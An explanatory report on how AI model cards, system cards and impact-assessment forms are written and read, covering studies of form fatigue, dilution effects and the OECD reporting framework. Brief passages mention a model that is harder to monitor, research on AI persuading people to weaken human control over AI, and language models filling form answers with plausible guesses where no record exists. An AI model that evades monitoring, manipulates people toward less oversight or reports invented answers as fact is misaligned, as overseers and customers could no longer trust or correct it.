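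Short summaries can also tell readers about some of the main problems, if the company chooses to include them. In the executive summary for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic admits that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it compared when working as an agent without the usual extra safeguards. In the summary for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". OpenAI acknowledges in a numbered list that Astra is harder to monitor than an earlier model, and its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* has much the same list.

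### Why longer cards look better

The cards for the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face average 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that more popular models tend to have more complete cards. Completeness had a rank correlation of 0.29 with downloads and 0.41 with likes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Each section that a developer adds makes a card both longer and more complete, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that length makes documentation better. Popular models also tend to come from teams with more staff and closer links to research, which is probably why so many of their cards include a citation. Such a team could build a better model, test it more thoroughly and write more about it, even if the extra text didn't help the reader.

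Some of the extra text is there to protect the developer. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of limitations sections contain a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is "not intended for production", compared with 12% among all models. A disclaimer this common among popular models does little to show which of them are safe.

In the experiment with 42 models, the researchers tried to measure how a detailed card affects downloads. They added the new cards in two batches and compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that got no new card. Downloads rose by 29% in the batch of 16, with a margin of error from about 11% to 48%. In the batch of 26 they rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% in the comparison group.

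The effect on downloads is uncertain. Combining the two batches gives an average rise of about 12%, nearly all of it from the smaller batch. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid the effect in the larger batch, but Thanksgiving fell on 24 November 2022, less than three weeks after both batches of cards went up, so it doesn't explain why only one batch improved.

The completeness scores can also make a card look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues give full marks to a field that doesn't apply to the model, so a developer who wrote "not applicable" in every field could get a very high score. The marks for other fields depend on how confident the language model is in the information it found, not on whether that information is true.

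Zhang and colleagues built a program that writes a model card from a model's scientific paper and web page, then fills in some of the missing fields using cards for similar models. In one example, it filled in the licence this way. The answer may be correct, but the licences of similar models can't confirm it, and the card looks more complete even if the answer is wrong.

Two groups of human evaluators ranked hand-prepared model cards above the program's, including for accuracy, but one of the two language models that judged the same methods ranked the hand-prepared cards last. Mamirov and colleagues scored their 50 models by a majority vote of three language models, so human readers might have ranked the 50 differently.

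## How AI teams fill in assessment forms

When a section of a published model card is blank, readers can't tell whether its author considered it carefully or never read the heading. To find out, researchers have to watch people fill in the forms. Most studies that did this used sessions of about an hour, which is too short to reveal much about fatigue. They show more about whether people make an effort in the first place.

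### Templates that staff ignored

For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI is short for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours in 2023 sitting in on meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation. The organisation's governance team wrote assessment templates, broke them down into steps, trained staff to use them and coached people in person.

The data scientists largely ignored the templates. One of them skipped the sections on fairness and validation and filled in only the part about data sources, which she needed for her current task. A developer said she would use the risk templates only if she had to. One team completed them, but did so afterwards and only to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this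 project".

A shorter template probably wouldn't have changed much here, because writing "no concerns" takes a few seconds on a form of any length. The forms the team completed for its clients may have been accurate, but they came too late to affect the design, and clients couldn't tell them from forms completed on time.

Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly to blame. Most well-known stories about AI bias concern race or gender, so people whose product has no obvious connection to either may conclude that they have nothing to assess and overlook risks to privacy or safety. The study covered only one organisation, and the researchers observed meetings and working sessions rather than everyday work. Staff might behave differently where the law requires the form.

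### Giving people a reason to answer

Nahar and colleagues then tested whether stories about harm would make people take the questions more seriously. They recruited 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already advocates of responsible AI. To attract such people, they advertised the study as one about evaluating machine-learning models in general.

Each person filled in two parts of Microsoft's impact assessment template about a project of their own. They did one part without help, and for the other they saw two short stories, written by a language model, about harm their system could cause. Some people got plain stories, while others got vivid ones that a longer procedure had made more surprising, concrete and severe. In one vivid story, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until a disabled employee is trapped inside.

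| Stories | Minutes without stories | Minutes with stories | Harms listed without stories | Harms listed with stories | New categories of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.5 | 8.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Vivid | 5.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

People who read vivid stories took three times as long as before, and they added over four times as many new categories of harm as people who read plain stories. Several people in the plain group skimmed the stories or tried to reuse them as answers. One asked whether to "just copy and paste" a story, and another wrote that the answer was whatever the generated scenarios had mentioned.

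The stories added about 350 words of reading to one part of the form, but the people who read the vivid ones still gave fuller answers. The type of story made little difference for the five participants who were already committed to responsible AI. This fits Krosnick's account of satisficing, in which motivation is one of three causes.

It also suggests that motivation may matter more than length. When Hanson and colleagues cut a third of the questions from a survey in Austria, the remaining answers didn't visibly improve. In this study, the questions stayed the same, and a change in motivation made a large difference. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the people and tasks were very different and neither study varied both length and motivation.

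The experiment has some weaknesses. Everyone did the part with stories second, so practice could explain some of the change, although that applies to both groups. The vivid group had also been faster on the first part, which left it more room to slow down, but the gap between the groups remained after statistical adjustment for this. More importantly, the researchers counted harms without checking whether they were realistic. The procedure favoured severe stories, and a language model judged 89% of the vivid ones relevant to the product, compared with 98% of the plain ones. A team might therefore write about a dramatic but unlikely harm and miss a common but less dramatic one.

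Stories would also be hard to use throughout a long form. At 16.6 minutes each, 20 parts with stories would take five and a half hours, compared with under two hours at the earlier pace. The stories might also stop working, since people had apparently become numb to news stories about bias after seeing so many. It would probably be better to save them for the few questions that matter most.

### Reminders in the coding tool

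An earlier experiment tried reminding people about the form while they wrote code. Data scientists often work in notebooks, documents that combine code, results and notes. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, built a tool that opens a model card next to the notebook. The tool briefly describes what belongs in a section when the user points at its heading, and lists any empty sections before the user exports the card.

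Sixteen people took part, and half of them used the tool. Everyone got a notebook with a poor model card and two tasks of about 20 minutes each, which involved choosing or building a model and updating the card. The researchers had deliberately made the card contradict the notebook in three places and didn't tell the participants.

Three people with the tool added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, and nobody without it did. This is weak evidence that the tool made a difference, because if three of the sixteen people would have written about ethics anyway, there is a 10% chance that all three would end up in the group with the tool. One of the three also got the tool only at the end of the session because of a technical fault.

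The tool didn't help people find errors. Those who had it fixed 9 of the 24 planted errors (three for each of eight people), and those without it fixed 10. The reminders may have changed what people wrote about, but they didn't make the cards more accurate. If the study had measured only completeness, the tool would have looked successful, even though more than half of the errors remained in both groups.

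People with the tool also tended to add fewer new sections to the card. They wrote more about the model's context, while people without it concentrated on the model's performance. They had only 20 minutes per task, so time spent on one topic probably left less for another, as in the example of the team with 40 hours.

### People worry about what the form mentions

The content of a form can also affect which risks people consider important. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) had 38 students work in small teams during an 80-minute class. Each team assessed an imaginary video chatbot using one of three templates, from Microsoft, the Canadian government or the US Chief Information Officers Council. Before and after the exercise, each student individually listed the three issues they thought the developers should address most carefully.

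Afterwards, students mentioned new concerns that their own template had asked about. Five who used Microsoft's template listed stereotyping, and nobody else did. Some who used the American template, the only one that asked about effects on people under 18, worried about children.

This is a good argument for adding questions, because a team may never consider a hazard that the form doesn't mention. But each student could list only three issues, so a new concern had to displace an old one. The list improved only if stereotyping was a bigger problem than the issue it replaced. A real team with limited time faces a similar choice, and the form's designer may have made that choice for the team without knowing anything about the product.

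Some students also raised concerns that nobody had listed beforehand, such as job losses. The templates may have prompted these concerns, but an hour of discussion alone might have done the same, and no team discussed the product without a template for comparison. Johnson and Heidari didn't run significance tests.

The students complained that the templates left out kinds of harm and included questions that didn't apply to their product. A designer can easily respond to the first complaint by adding a question. For example, one student pointed out that the Canadian form had nothing on accessibility, and the government has since added questions about it. Removing a question is harder, because one that is irrelevant to a chatbot may be essential for a medical device. This may be one reason forms keep growing.

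Other complaints were about accuracy. The students had only a one-paragraph description of the product, and one team said it "made a lot of assumptions" to answer the questions. Real teams may have the same problem if they fill in a form at the start of design, as Canada requires, before anyone has chosen the data or the model. Technical staff may also have to guess at legal questions, and one student wrote that the technical members of the team didn't know the terminology.

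Two comments about the Canadian form show how easily a team could get a better score without making the system safer. One student wanted to see which other answers "would result in a lower score". The student may have wanted to learn how to reduce the risk, but a team could use the same information to pick answers that lower the score. Another noticed that many of the mitigation questions ask only whether a procedure exists, so an organisation can write its own and decide what it contains.

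### When a shorter form is worse

In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), readers preferred a fuller report. The researchers developed a template with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts, revising it until people stopped raising new problems. Two employees who had worked on a meeting app then responded to 32 statements about it, and the researchers arranged their responses into a report. Two compliance experts checked the report and found no inconsistencies.

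Thirteen other people read this report and one with a more common three-section structure: intended use, risks and mitigation. They rated the fuller report more complete and broader in scope, and found both easy to navigate. Cutting a form down to three headings could therefore make it seem less complete without making it noticeably easier to use.

However, the two reports had nearly the same content. The simpler one described the app's use in full sentences, grouped the risks differently and left out the benefits. The higher ratings may therefore be due more to better organisation than to extra information. Those ratings measure how complete the report seemed, not whether it was accurate. The study is a reason to be careful about merging sections, but it doesn't show that longer forms get more accurate answers.

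A small survey of experts shows how a questionnaire can be too detailed or too coarse. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) wanted to know how likely AI systems are to talk people into decisions that weaken human control over AI. The first draft of their questionnaire asked for an estimate of every variable in their model of the risk. People found it slow to complete and had trouble reasoning in that much detail.

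The researchers then went to the other extreme and asked for a single judgment of each scenario's risk. This was also too demanding, because people had to consider how often such a decision comes up, how much persuasion would affect it and how bad the result would be. The researchers also couldn't tell from the answers which of these factors had led someone to rank a scenario as risky. The final version had 24 questions: four about each of five scenarios and four general ones. None of the eight experts whose answers the researchers analysed complained about the level of detail.

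The shortest draft asked for a single judgment per scenario, but it was still hard to answer because each question combined several judgments. AI forms that ask for an "overall risk level" do the same. Separate questions also made disagreements easier to interpret. The experts disagreed widely about which scenarios were riskiest, and their other answers helped Levy and colleagues trace this to different views on how well persuasion would work.

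Splitting a judgment into parts can change it as well as explain it, though, as happened when auditors rated the likelihood and magnitude of fraud separately. Levy and colleagues had no true answers to check against, so they can't say which version was most accurate. Their experience is mainly a reason to test a form on a few people before publishing it, which took them three attempts even with a small survey.

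### Answers drafted by language models

Six of the people who read Bogucka and colleagues' reports wanted software to help fill them in. A language model with access to a company's documents can draft answers to hundreds of questions. If respondents' fatigue were the only problem with long questionnaires, such a model would largely solve it.

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) tested a more limited kind of help. In ten workshops, 54 people worked in teams to list the benefits and risks of a product and ways to reduce the risks. Some teams had an AI assistant that could suggest ideas, group them and look up past incidents. Six workshops were about a chatbot companion and four about a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant.

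| Product | Ideas | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Benefits | 29 | 68 |
| Chatbot | Risks | 80 | 96 |
| Chatbot | Mitigations | 54 | 78 |
| Kidney system | Benefits | 27 | 33 |
| Kidney system | Risks | 42 | 46 |
| Kidney system | Mitigations | 29 | 59 |

For the chatbot, teams with AI produced 48% more ideas, and outside raters scored those ideas higher on most measures, such as plausibility. For the kidney system, teams with AI produced 41% more ideas by these counts, though Govers and colleagues give 22%, which matches the increase in benefits alone. Those ideas were only slightly better, apart from somewhat more distinctive risks and more effective mitigations. The assistant seems to have been less useful on a specialised subject, where teams probably also found its suggestions harder to judge.

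Most of the additional ideas were benefits and mitigations. The number of risks rose by only 20% for the chatbot and 10% for the kidney system, while the number of mitigations for the kidney system doubled. On a form that gives credit for mitigation, as Canada's does, a team could use such a list to make its system look much safer, but the system is safer only if the team carries out the mitigations.

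People who had AI help with the chatbot also ended up less anxious about it and more willing to recommend it. That may be reasonable if they had found good ways to reduce the risks. But a long list of AI-suggested safeguards might reassure people without good reason, as the disclosure checklist did with auditors.

These comparisons involve very few teams, three against three for the chatbot and two against two for the kidney system, so one unusually talkative team could have changed the results a lot. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI, so the results may not apply when a language model drafts the entire form.

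The workshops suggest when people will rely too much on a draft. Teams mostly turned to the assistant when they had run out of ideas or time, and one participant said that under pressure people became "less critical of what the tool said". In Nahar and colleagues' study, the participants who tried to copy the plain stories were also using text from a language model. People who don't care about a question, or have no time for it, may well accept whatever the model has written.

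When a model drafts the answers, the respondent has to check them instead of writing them, which can be just as tedious. Suppose a model drafts all 320 answers to the AI-CAIQ and 5% of them are wrong. The 16 errors are scattered among 304 correct answers and written just as fluently. At five minutes per answer, checking the whole form takes about 27 hours. If the vendor skips this and sends the form to 20 customers, each would have to check it themselves, which would take over 530 hours in total. It would probably take even longer because the customers can't see the vendor's records, and most of them won't do it.

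Fluent drafts can also hide warning signs. Suppose 60% of teams that never tested for bias give a vague answer about it, compared with 10% of teams that did. A customer who sees a vague answer then has good reason to ask more questions. If a language model turns every team's notes into a confident paragraph, the customer loses that clue. Contradictions between answers can also reveal a false or careless response, but a model can remove them without anyone finding out which answer was right.

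How serious this problem is depends on the question. If the question is whether the company reviews its audit policies every year, a model may find the answer in the policies themselves. If the question is which groups of users the system serves badly, and nobody has tested this, the documents don't contain the answer. The correct response is then "we don't know", but a model may write something plausible based on similar products, as Zhang and colleagues' program did when it filled in a missing licence. People who design these forms could discourage this by accepting "unknown" as an answer and requiring a link to a specific record for any other answer. The customer could then check a random sample of the links.

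A language model might also answer less accurately when it gets many questions at once, because it has to match each one to the right passage in a large collection of documents. If it makes later answers consistent with earlier ones, an early mistake could also lead to more errors. A vendor could test this with 50 questions whose answers its staff have already verified. The staff would ask the model each question in a separate session, then ask all 50 together in several random orders, and compare the number of errors.

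If the model did worse when given all the questions at once, the vendor could keep asking them one at a time. This would be impractical when surveying people, but it takes little effort with a model. The separate answers might contradict each other more often, and those contradictions would help the staff decide which answers to check first.

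## Readers of short and long AI documents

Even if all the answers on a form are accurate, someone still has to read them and decide what to do. In experiments, readers mostly do better with short documents. But these experiments usually changed other things besides length, and few could test whether the reader's judgment was right.

### A card and a report with the same content

Readers in an earlier study preferred a fuller impact assessment report to one with only three headings. The same research group later designed a much shorter format, a card that states an AI system's purpose and its risk level under the EU's AI Act (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025, *Impact Assessment Card*). A table on the card pairs each risk with a way to reduce it and marks who is affected. The card also covers the benefits, the data and models, and how to report a problem. It is written in plain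 language, in phrases of about eight to eleven words. The researchers compared it with a report that had the same content in more descriptive prose.

Sixty-five AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public took part in the study. Each person read the card for one imaginary system and the report for another. One system recognised shoppers' faces at a supermarket checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. After each document, the developers and experts wrote an email advising an ethics committee for or against the system. Members of the public wrote to the organisation using the system, either to thank it or to ask it to remove the system.

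| Group | Quality (1–5), report | Quality (1–5), card | Arguments, report | Arguments, card | Time, report | Time, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Across all three groups, emails written with the card scored 3.33 on average, and those written with the report scored 2.12. People also wrote faster with the card, and the experts gained about as much as everyone else.

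This is good evidence for using fewer words, but it doesn't show that a form should have fewer questions, because both documents covered the same topics. It also doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the card had simpler language and a different layout. A report that paired risks with mitigations in a clear table might have worked just as well.

The scoring may also have favoured the card. An email needed at least two risks and two mitigations to score 3, and more than two of each to score 4. The card listed risks and mitigations side by side in short phrases, so they were easy to find and reuse. Two of the paper's authors scored the emails without being told which document the writer had read, and they agreed 85% of the time. But an email that echoed the card's wording could have shown them that its writer had read the card.

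The scores measured how well people justified a decision, not whether the decision was right. The systems were imaginary, and an email could earn full marks for supporting or opposing them. To test whether the card helps officials reject unsafe systems, researchers would have to use real systems whose later record they know.

Even the report was short compared with system cards of 200 pages or more. People read it and wrote their email in under ten minutes on average, far too little time to read a system card of that length. A card's advantage over documents that long could be much larger, but people also read long documents differently, by searching them or going straight to one section.

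Among the public, 70% preferred the card, but only 58% of the developers and experts did. One developer worried that "there may be something missing in the big picture", and a compliance expert wanted the report's detail for a thorough analysis. People who advised against a system were less likely to prefer the card than people who recommended one, perhaps because an objection needs more evidence. Bogucka and colleagues don't think cards can replace detailed reports, particularly when a company has to prove that it complies with the law.

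### Longer cards are harder to understand but may win more trust

Bracamonte, Pape and colleagues tested short and long versions of a model card on non-experts in 2023. According to Bogucka and colleagues, people found the longer versions harder to understand and interpret. But the short version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy.

People understood the longer card less well, so they had less basis for trusting the AI more. More trust would be reasonable if the extra text had described good safety tests. Readers may instead have taken the card's length as a sign that the developer had been careful, much as auditors became more lenient after completing a disclosure checklist. If so, a developer who wants customers' trust would have a reason to publish a long card even if few customers can follow it. The effect was small, though, and it concerned people's impressions of the AI, not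 whether they went on to use it.

### How irrelevant facts weaken relevant ones

Long documents can also mislead people who read every word. One cause is the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts make people respond less strongly to relevant ones. This effect is the usual explanation for why fraud checklists reassured auditors.

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley demonstrated the dilution effect in 1981. They asked people to predict, for example, how much electric shock a stranger would tolerate or how many films the stranger had seen. Some people got only useful information, and others got the same information plus irrelevant details. The irrelevant details made the predictions less extreme. *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments* (Perry, 2015) recounts that when people judged how likely someone was to be a child abuser, more irrelevant details produced more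 dilution.

Nisbett and colleagues explained this by suggesting that people judge by resemblance. Someone who hardly studies fits the picture of a failing student. Adding that the person plays tennis and keeps houseplants weakens the fit, even though neither detail has anything to do with grades.

A small calculation shows how this could affect the reader of a system card. Suppose half of all systems are unsafe, and the card contains one warning that is four times as common among unsafe systems as among safe ones. The chance that this system is unsafe is then 80%. The card also gives six facts, such as the release date and the supported languages, that are equally common in both groups. Each of these multiplies the odds by 1, so the answer should stay at 80%. But a reader who goes by the overall impression may in effect average the seven multipliers. Their geometric mean is

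4^(1/7) ≈ 1.2

which gives a chance of only 55%.

Having to explain a judgment doesn't necessarily stop irrelevant details from influencing it. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, had 160 students predict another student's grades. Some learned only that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, while others also learned irrelevant details, such as that he was cheerful and played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. Among students who answered anonymously, predictions were 0.58 grade points away from the average with study hours alone and 0.32 with the added details. Among students who expected to explain their answers in an interview, the distance fell from 0.62 to 0.11.

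The students who expected an interview tried harder to use all the information they were given. One decided that the man's cheerfulness showed superficiality and would hurt his grades. The same effort helped when the extra facts were relevant, because these students then made bolder predictions than the anonymous students did. So if much of an AI form is padding, an official who has to defend a decision might read it more carefully and still make a worse judgment.

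### Do professionals make the same mistake?

Hoffman and Patton (1997), in *Accountability, the dilution effect, and conservatism in auditors' fraud judgments*, gave auditors six cases and asked how likely fraud was in each. Every case had two strong signs of fraud, and some also had irrelevant information about the client, which lowered the auditors' estimates. Some auditors had been warned that they might have to defend their answers to a panel of experienced colleagues. The warning made them more suspicious overall, but the irrelevant information still diluted their judgments. Unlike the students, they were no more susceptible to this than those who answered anonymously.

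These auditors averaged at most three and a half years' experience. Perry describes a later experiment by Shelton (1999), in which irrelevant information affected senior auditors but made no significant difference to managers and partners, who rank above them. That is more encouraging for a regulator with veteran staff than for a company where a junior buyer reads the vendor's answers.

Glover (1997) found that auditors under time pressure were less influenced by irrelevant information, apparently because they filtered it out. This is not a good reason for officials to rush, since Perry also reviews several experiments in which time pressure made auditors less effective, and someone who skims a 300-page card may filter out the warning too.

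In Perry's own experiment with 149 auditors and other accounting professionals, irrelevant client information diluted judgments of risk, lowering high estimates and raising low ones. Padding a questionnaire answer should therefore help vendors with bad results and slightly hurt vendors with good ones.

Investors are also susceptible to dilution. Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017), in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, cite an experiment by Fanning, Agoglia and Piercey (2015) in which investors judged a company's risk from lawsuits. The experiment dealt with disclosure thresholds, which set how serious a risk must be before a company reports it. Lowering the threshold adds minor lawsuits to a filing, and these could make a major one look less alarming. An AI reporting rule that requires disclosure of every known limitation, however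 small, could likewise make a serious limitation look less alarming. The experiment covered only lawsuit risk, though, and reading a whole annual report is a different task.

The effect is well established. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) reports four studies in which a total of 2,535 people judged the character of good and bad people less extremely when the descriptions included irrelevant information. The effect was more robust for bad people. But *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, by Peters and Rothbart, found that irrelevant details can also strengthen a judgment, depending on how typical they are of the kind of person described. By the same logic, an irrelevant detail that fits a reader's idea of a careless company, such as spelling mistakes on its website, might make a real warning seem stronger.

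### Short documents can make people overreact

Less extreme judgments are worse only if the more extreme ones were about right. *A dilution effect without dilution* (Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments using a task with objectively correct answers. As usual, people gave weaker judgments when irrelevant evidence accompanied the relevant evidence, but those judgments were fairly accurate. When people saw the relevant evidence alone, they overestimated its strength. The best explanation was that they filled in the missing evidence with guesses that favored the same conclusion.

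The auditors in Eilifsen and colleagues' study may have done this too. The main analysis covered 108 people, 70 of them practising auditors and the rest graduate students. They saw three warning signs of fraud and estimated its likelihood, then saw three irrelevant facts and estimated it again. When the irrelevant facts favoured the company, people who answered with a percentage lowered their estimates by an average of 25 percentage points.

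This may be a less serious mistake than it looks, because lowering a typical first estimate by 25 points would have brought it closer to the study's benchmark, which put the likelihood of fraud at about 8%. The first estimates of people who answered in percentages missed the benchmark by an average of 54 points, and an error that large has to be mostly on the high side. The benchmark came from an earlier study without the three warning signs, so the true likelihood was probably higher than 8%, but the first estimates may well still have been too high.

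A short AI card could cause the same problem. If it gives little more than one bad test result, readers may assume that the rest is bad too and reject a reasonably safe system. If it gives little more than one good result, they may approve a dangerous system. Adding the results of other relevant tests would help in both cases, because readers would no longer have to guess. A card can safely leave out text that has no bearing on the decision.

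Rewording the question may reduce dilution without any cuts. Eilifsen and colleagues asked some people how many similar companies would turn out to be fraudulent, instead of asking for a percentage. Favourable but irrelevant facts lowered their estimates by 8 points, compared with 25 points when people were asked for a percentage. The evidence for this was weaker among the 63 people who agreed with the study's experts about which facts were relevant.

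Labelling the irrelevant material might also work. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005) argues that people give weight to irrelevant facts partly because they expect speakers to mention things only for a reason. In its experiment on product descriptions, dilution disappeared when people had reason to doubt that this expectation applied. A form could similarly label a section "standard text, unchanged since the last version". But Eilifsen and colleagues doubt that the conversational explanation applies to auditors, who separate relevant from irrelevant evidence every day.

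### A short front page and a full annex

Specialists have good reason to object to short documents. A researcher who wants to repeat a test needs the exact settings, and an investigator may need a detail that seemed unimportant when the developer wrote the card. Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024), in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, offer a plain-language model description that gives policymakers enough understanding to ask follow-up questions, but they accept that AI researchers would need more. They also argue that policymakers sometimes need information that model cards leave out, such as the sources of training data.

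Software makes the objection stronger, because a search tool or language model can go through 300 pages in moments, when a person couldn't read them in an afternoon. These tools can find only what the developer has written down, so cutting the full text would make them less useful.

A layered document is meant to serve both groups with a short front page and a full annex. Bogucka and colleagues' card has a QR code that links to the full report. Gilbert, Adler and colleagues, writing about AI in health care, say that model cards and "nutrition labels" should link to deeper layers of detail, and that developers should test them on users and use the results to improve them. The British standard that separates a plain public sheet from the technical ones takes the same approach, as do the summaries Anthropic publishes alongside its system cards.

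Putting a summary on the front page and the full answers in an annex helps readers, but it doesn't reduce the work for respondents. The team still has to answer every question, and someone also has to write the summary and keep it consistent with the annex. If the answers are poor because the team ran out of time, even a good summary will repeat their errors.

Many readers will stop at the front page, so what goes on it matters a great deal. Suppose 5% of readers open the annex, and 20% of those notice a serious problem that appears only there. Each reader then has a 1% chance of finding it. If 300 people independently read the card of a famous model, the chance that at least one finds the problem is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If a small vendor's form has five readers, the chance is about 5%. Customers of an obscure product therefore need the worst results on the front page.

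Search tools only partly solve this, because the reader has to know what to look for. A customer who searched Anthropic's June card for "bias" or "privacy" would probably have missed the statement that some safeguards would be invisible to users. A customer could instead ask a language model to list anything unusual in the document, but would then depend on the model's selection, which might leave out the same things as the company's own summary.

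A regulator or a group of customers could fix the contents of the front page so that companies can't fill it with their best results. Even experts may find it hard to agree on those contents. Eilifsen and colleagues used three warning signs that all seven of their experienced audit managers considered indicative of fraud. But a third of the people who completed the questionnaire classified at least one of the three as no sign of fraud, and the researchers left those people out of the analysis. Designers could choose the items by checking which answers differ between safe and unsafe systems, instead of relying on opinion.

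## Two official AI reporting forms and the moves to cut them

In 2026, officials redesigned one AI reporting form and decided to drop another, partly to reduce the work they required. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, redesigned the questions on its voluntary form for AI companies. The US government decided to drop a list of facts that American vendors had to disclose about their medical prediction software.

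### Thirty-nine answers that nobody checked

The G7 governments agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). They then asked the OECD for a way to see whether companies followed it. The first version of the resulting form came out in February 2025, with 39 questions in seven sections, on topics from how an organisation identifies risks to how it labels AI-generated content.

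Organisations had to answer all 39 questions. The OECD secretariat checked that they had done so, that they were based in an eligible country and that the links in their reports worked, but it did not check whether the answers were true. Organisations had to attest to that themselves. The OECD could remove a company from its public list for giving false information, but it had no routine way of detecting it.

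*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by November 2025. The review came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group. Google, Microsoft and Amazon submitted reports and also donate to Brookings, and one of the review's authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it came out. The review is still fairly critical of large companies.

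It found four weaknesses in the answers:

- Organisations described tests and safety programmes but rarely gave numbers, such as error rates.
- Most of them didn't clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do.
- About a third relied on cross-references to their own earlier answers.
- Some linked to other documents instead of answering.

The cross-references could be a sign of satisficing, but they could also mean that the questions overlapped. If eight companies independently find that they have already answered a question, the designer can probably delete it without losing information. The OECD could count the cross-references for each question to find which questions to merge. Links are a different problem because a company can edit the linked page at any time, and a reader a year later can't tell what the original answer was.

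### Nine pages or sixty

The 24 reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, although every organisation answered the same questions. The annex to Bogen, Kerry and colleagues' review lists the length of each report and the size of the organisation behind it. These figures give only modest support to the expectation that large organisations write more because they have more staff and more to describe.

| Organisations | Reports | Median pages | Range |
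|---|---|---|---|
| Large, United States | 6 | 29 | 10–60 |
| Large, Japan | 8 | 16 | 12–18 |
| Large, other countries | 4 | 20.5 | 12–43 |
| Fewer than 250 employees | 6 | 13.5 | 9–27 |

Among large organisations, report length varied by country at least as much as it varied by size across all organisations. All eight large Japanese companies wrote between 12 and 18 pages, while five of the six large American ones wrote 23 or more and the sixth, Anthropic, wrote 10. MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, wrote 22 pages, and a South Korean school wrote 14.

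Page count is a poor guide to how much a report discloses. The second-longest report, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, which marked several sections as not applicable because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems. AI21 Labs submitted only 12 pages in the same year it was among the three highest scorers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Bogen and colleagues also found that larger firms tended to link to existing documents, while smaller ones answered on the form itself. A short report from a big developer may therefore link to hundreds of pages of other material.

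None of this looks much like fatigue, although the review doesn't report whether answers became less detailed towards the end of the form. Small developers wrote in detail about testing but said little about governance. A more likely reason than fatigue is that a firm of eight people has hardly any governance structure to describe.

### Were the questions too vague?

Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the form. Many questions amounted to "Does your organization do X?", so a company could answer truthfully and completely by saying that it did. When asked about privacy, for example, companies tended to say they had privacy policies. Few explained how they removed personal details from training data or kept the model from revealing what users had typed.

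This explanation is plausible, but the review can't show how much of the vagueness the wording caused. Every organisation faced the same wording, so the wording can't explain why some gave much more detail than others. It might explain the faults that nearly all shared, such as the missing numbers, though any company could still have volunteered an error rate. Some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny gave less detail than others even though they had the staff to say more, and reluctance seems a better explanation for that than confusion.

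The review recommends more specific sub-questions, such as how a company decides which risks to prioritise, whether its safety team is independent of the people selling the product, who has the authority to stop a release, and what the board oversees. These would lengthen the form but might not add much work. Some organisations told the reviewers that the open questions took time because they first had to decide what to include and how to present it. The expert survey on AI persuasion had a similar problem when its designers cut it to one broad judgment per scenario.

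Specific questions can still get empty answers. All seven of the review's examples could be answered with "yes", such as whether the report discusses "oversight by the Board". They were meant to prompt a fuller description, but a company that answered the old questions with "we have a policy" could answer these with "the board receives regular updates". A stock phrase would be harder to use if the form asked for the date of the last release that the safety team delayed, and the reason. Bogen and colleagues also warn that demanding too much detail could put off small organisations, which matters because the form is voluntary.

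### Version 2.0 has fewer questions, or more

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, calling it "new and streamlined". The first version was free text, as Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications notes in its guide for companies, while the new one combines written answers with checkboxes.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, a fifth fewer than the previous version, but it also has 43 lettered follow-ups, for a total of 74. Many of these are checkbox lists that take a minute or two, so the new form could have more questions than the old one and still be less work.

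Respondents first say whether they develop models, build applications on them or use AI systems. Labels then show which questions the OECD recommends for each role.

| Role | Numbered questions | Follow-ups to those questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | 30 | 42 | 72 |
| Application developer | 30 | 42 | 72 |
| Deployer | 22 | 31 | 53 |

With the labels, deployers can skip nine of the numbered questions, such as those on how they secure test environments and where training data came from. Each kind of developer can skip only one, so the labels mainly help organisations that use AI systems without developing them. Sorting by role should also make reports easier to compare, since in the first round eight organisations wrote mainly as developers, six as deployers, and the rest took some other approach.

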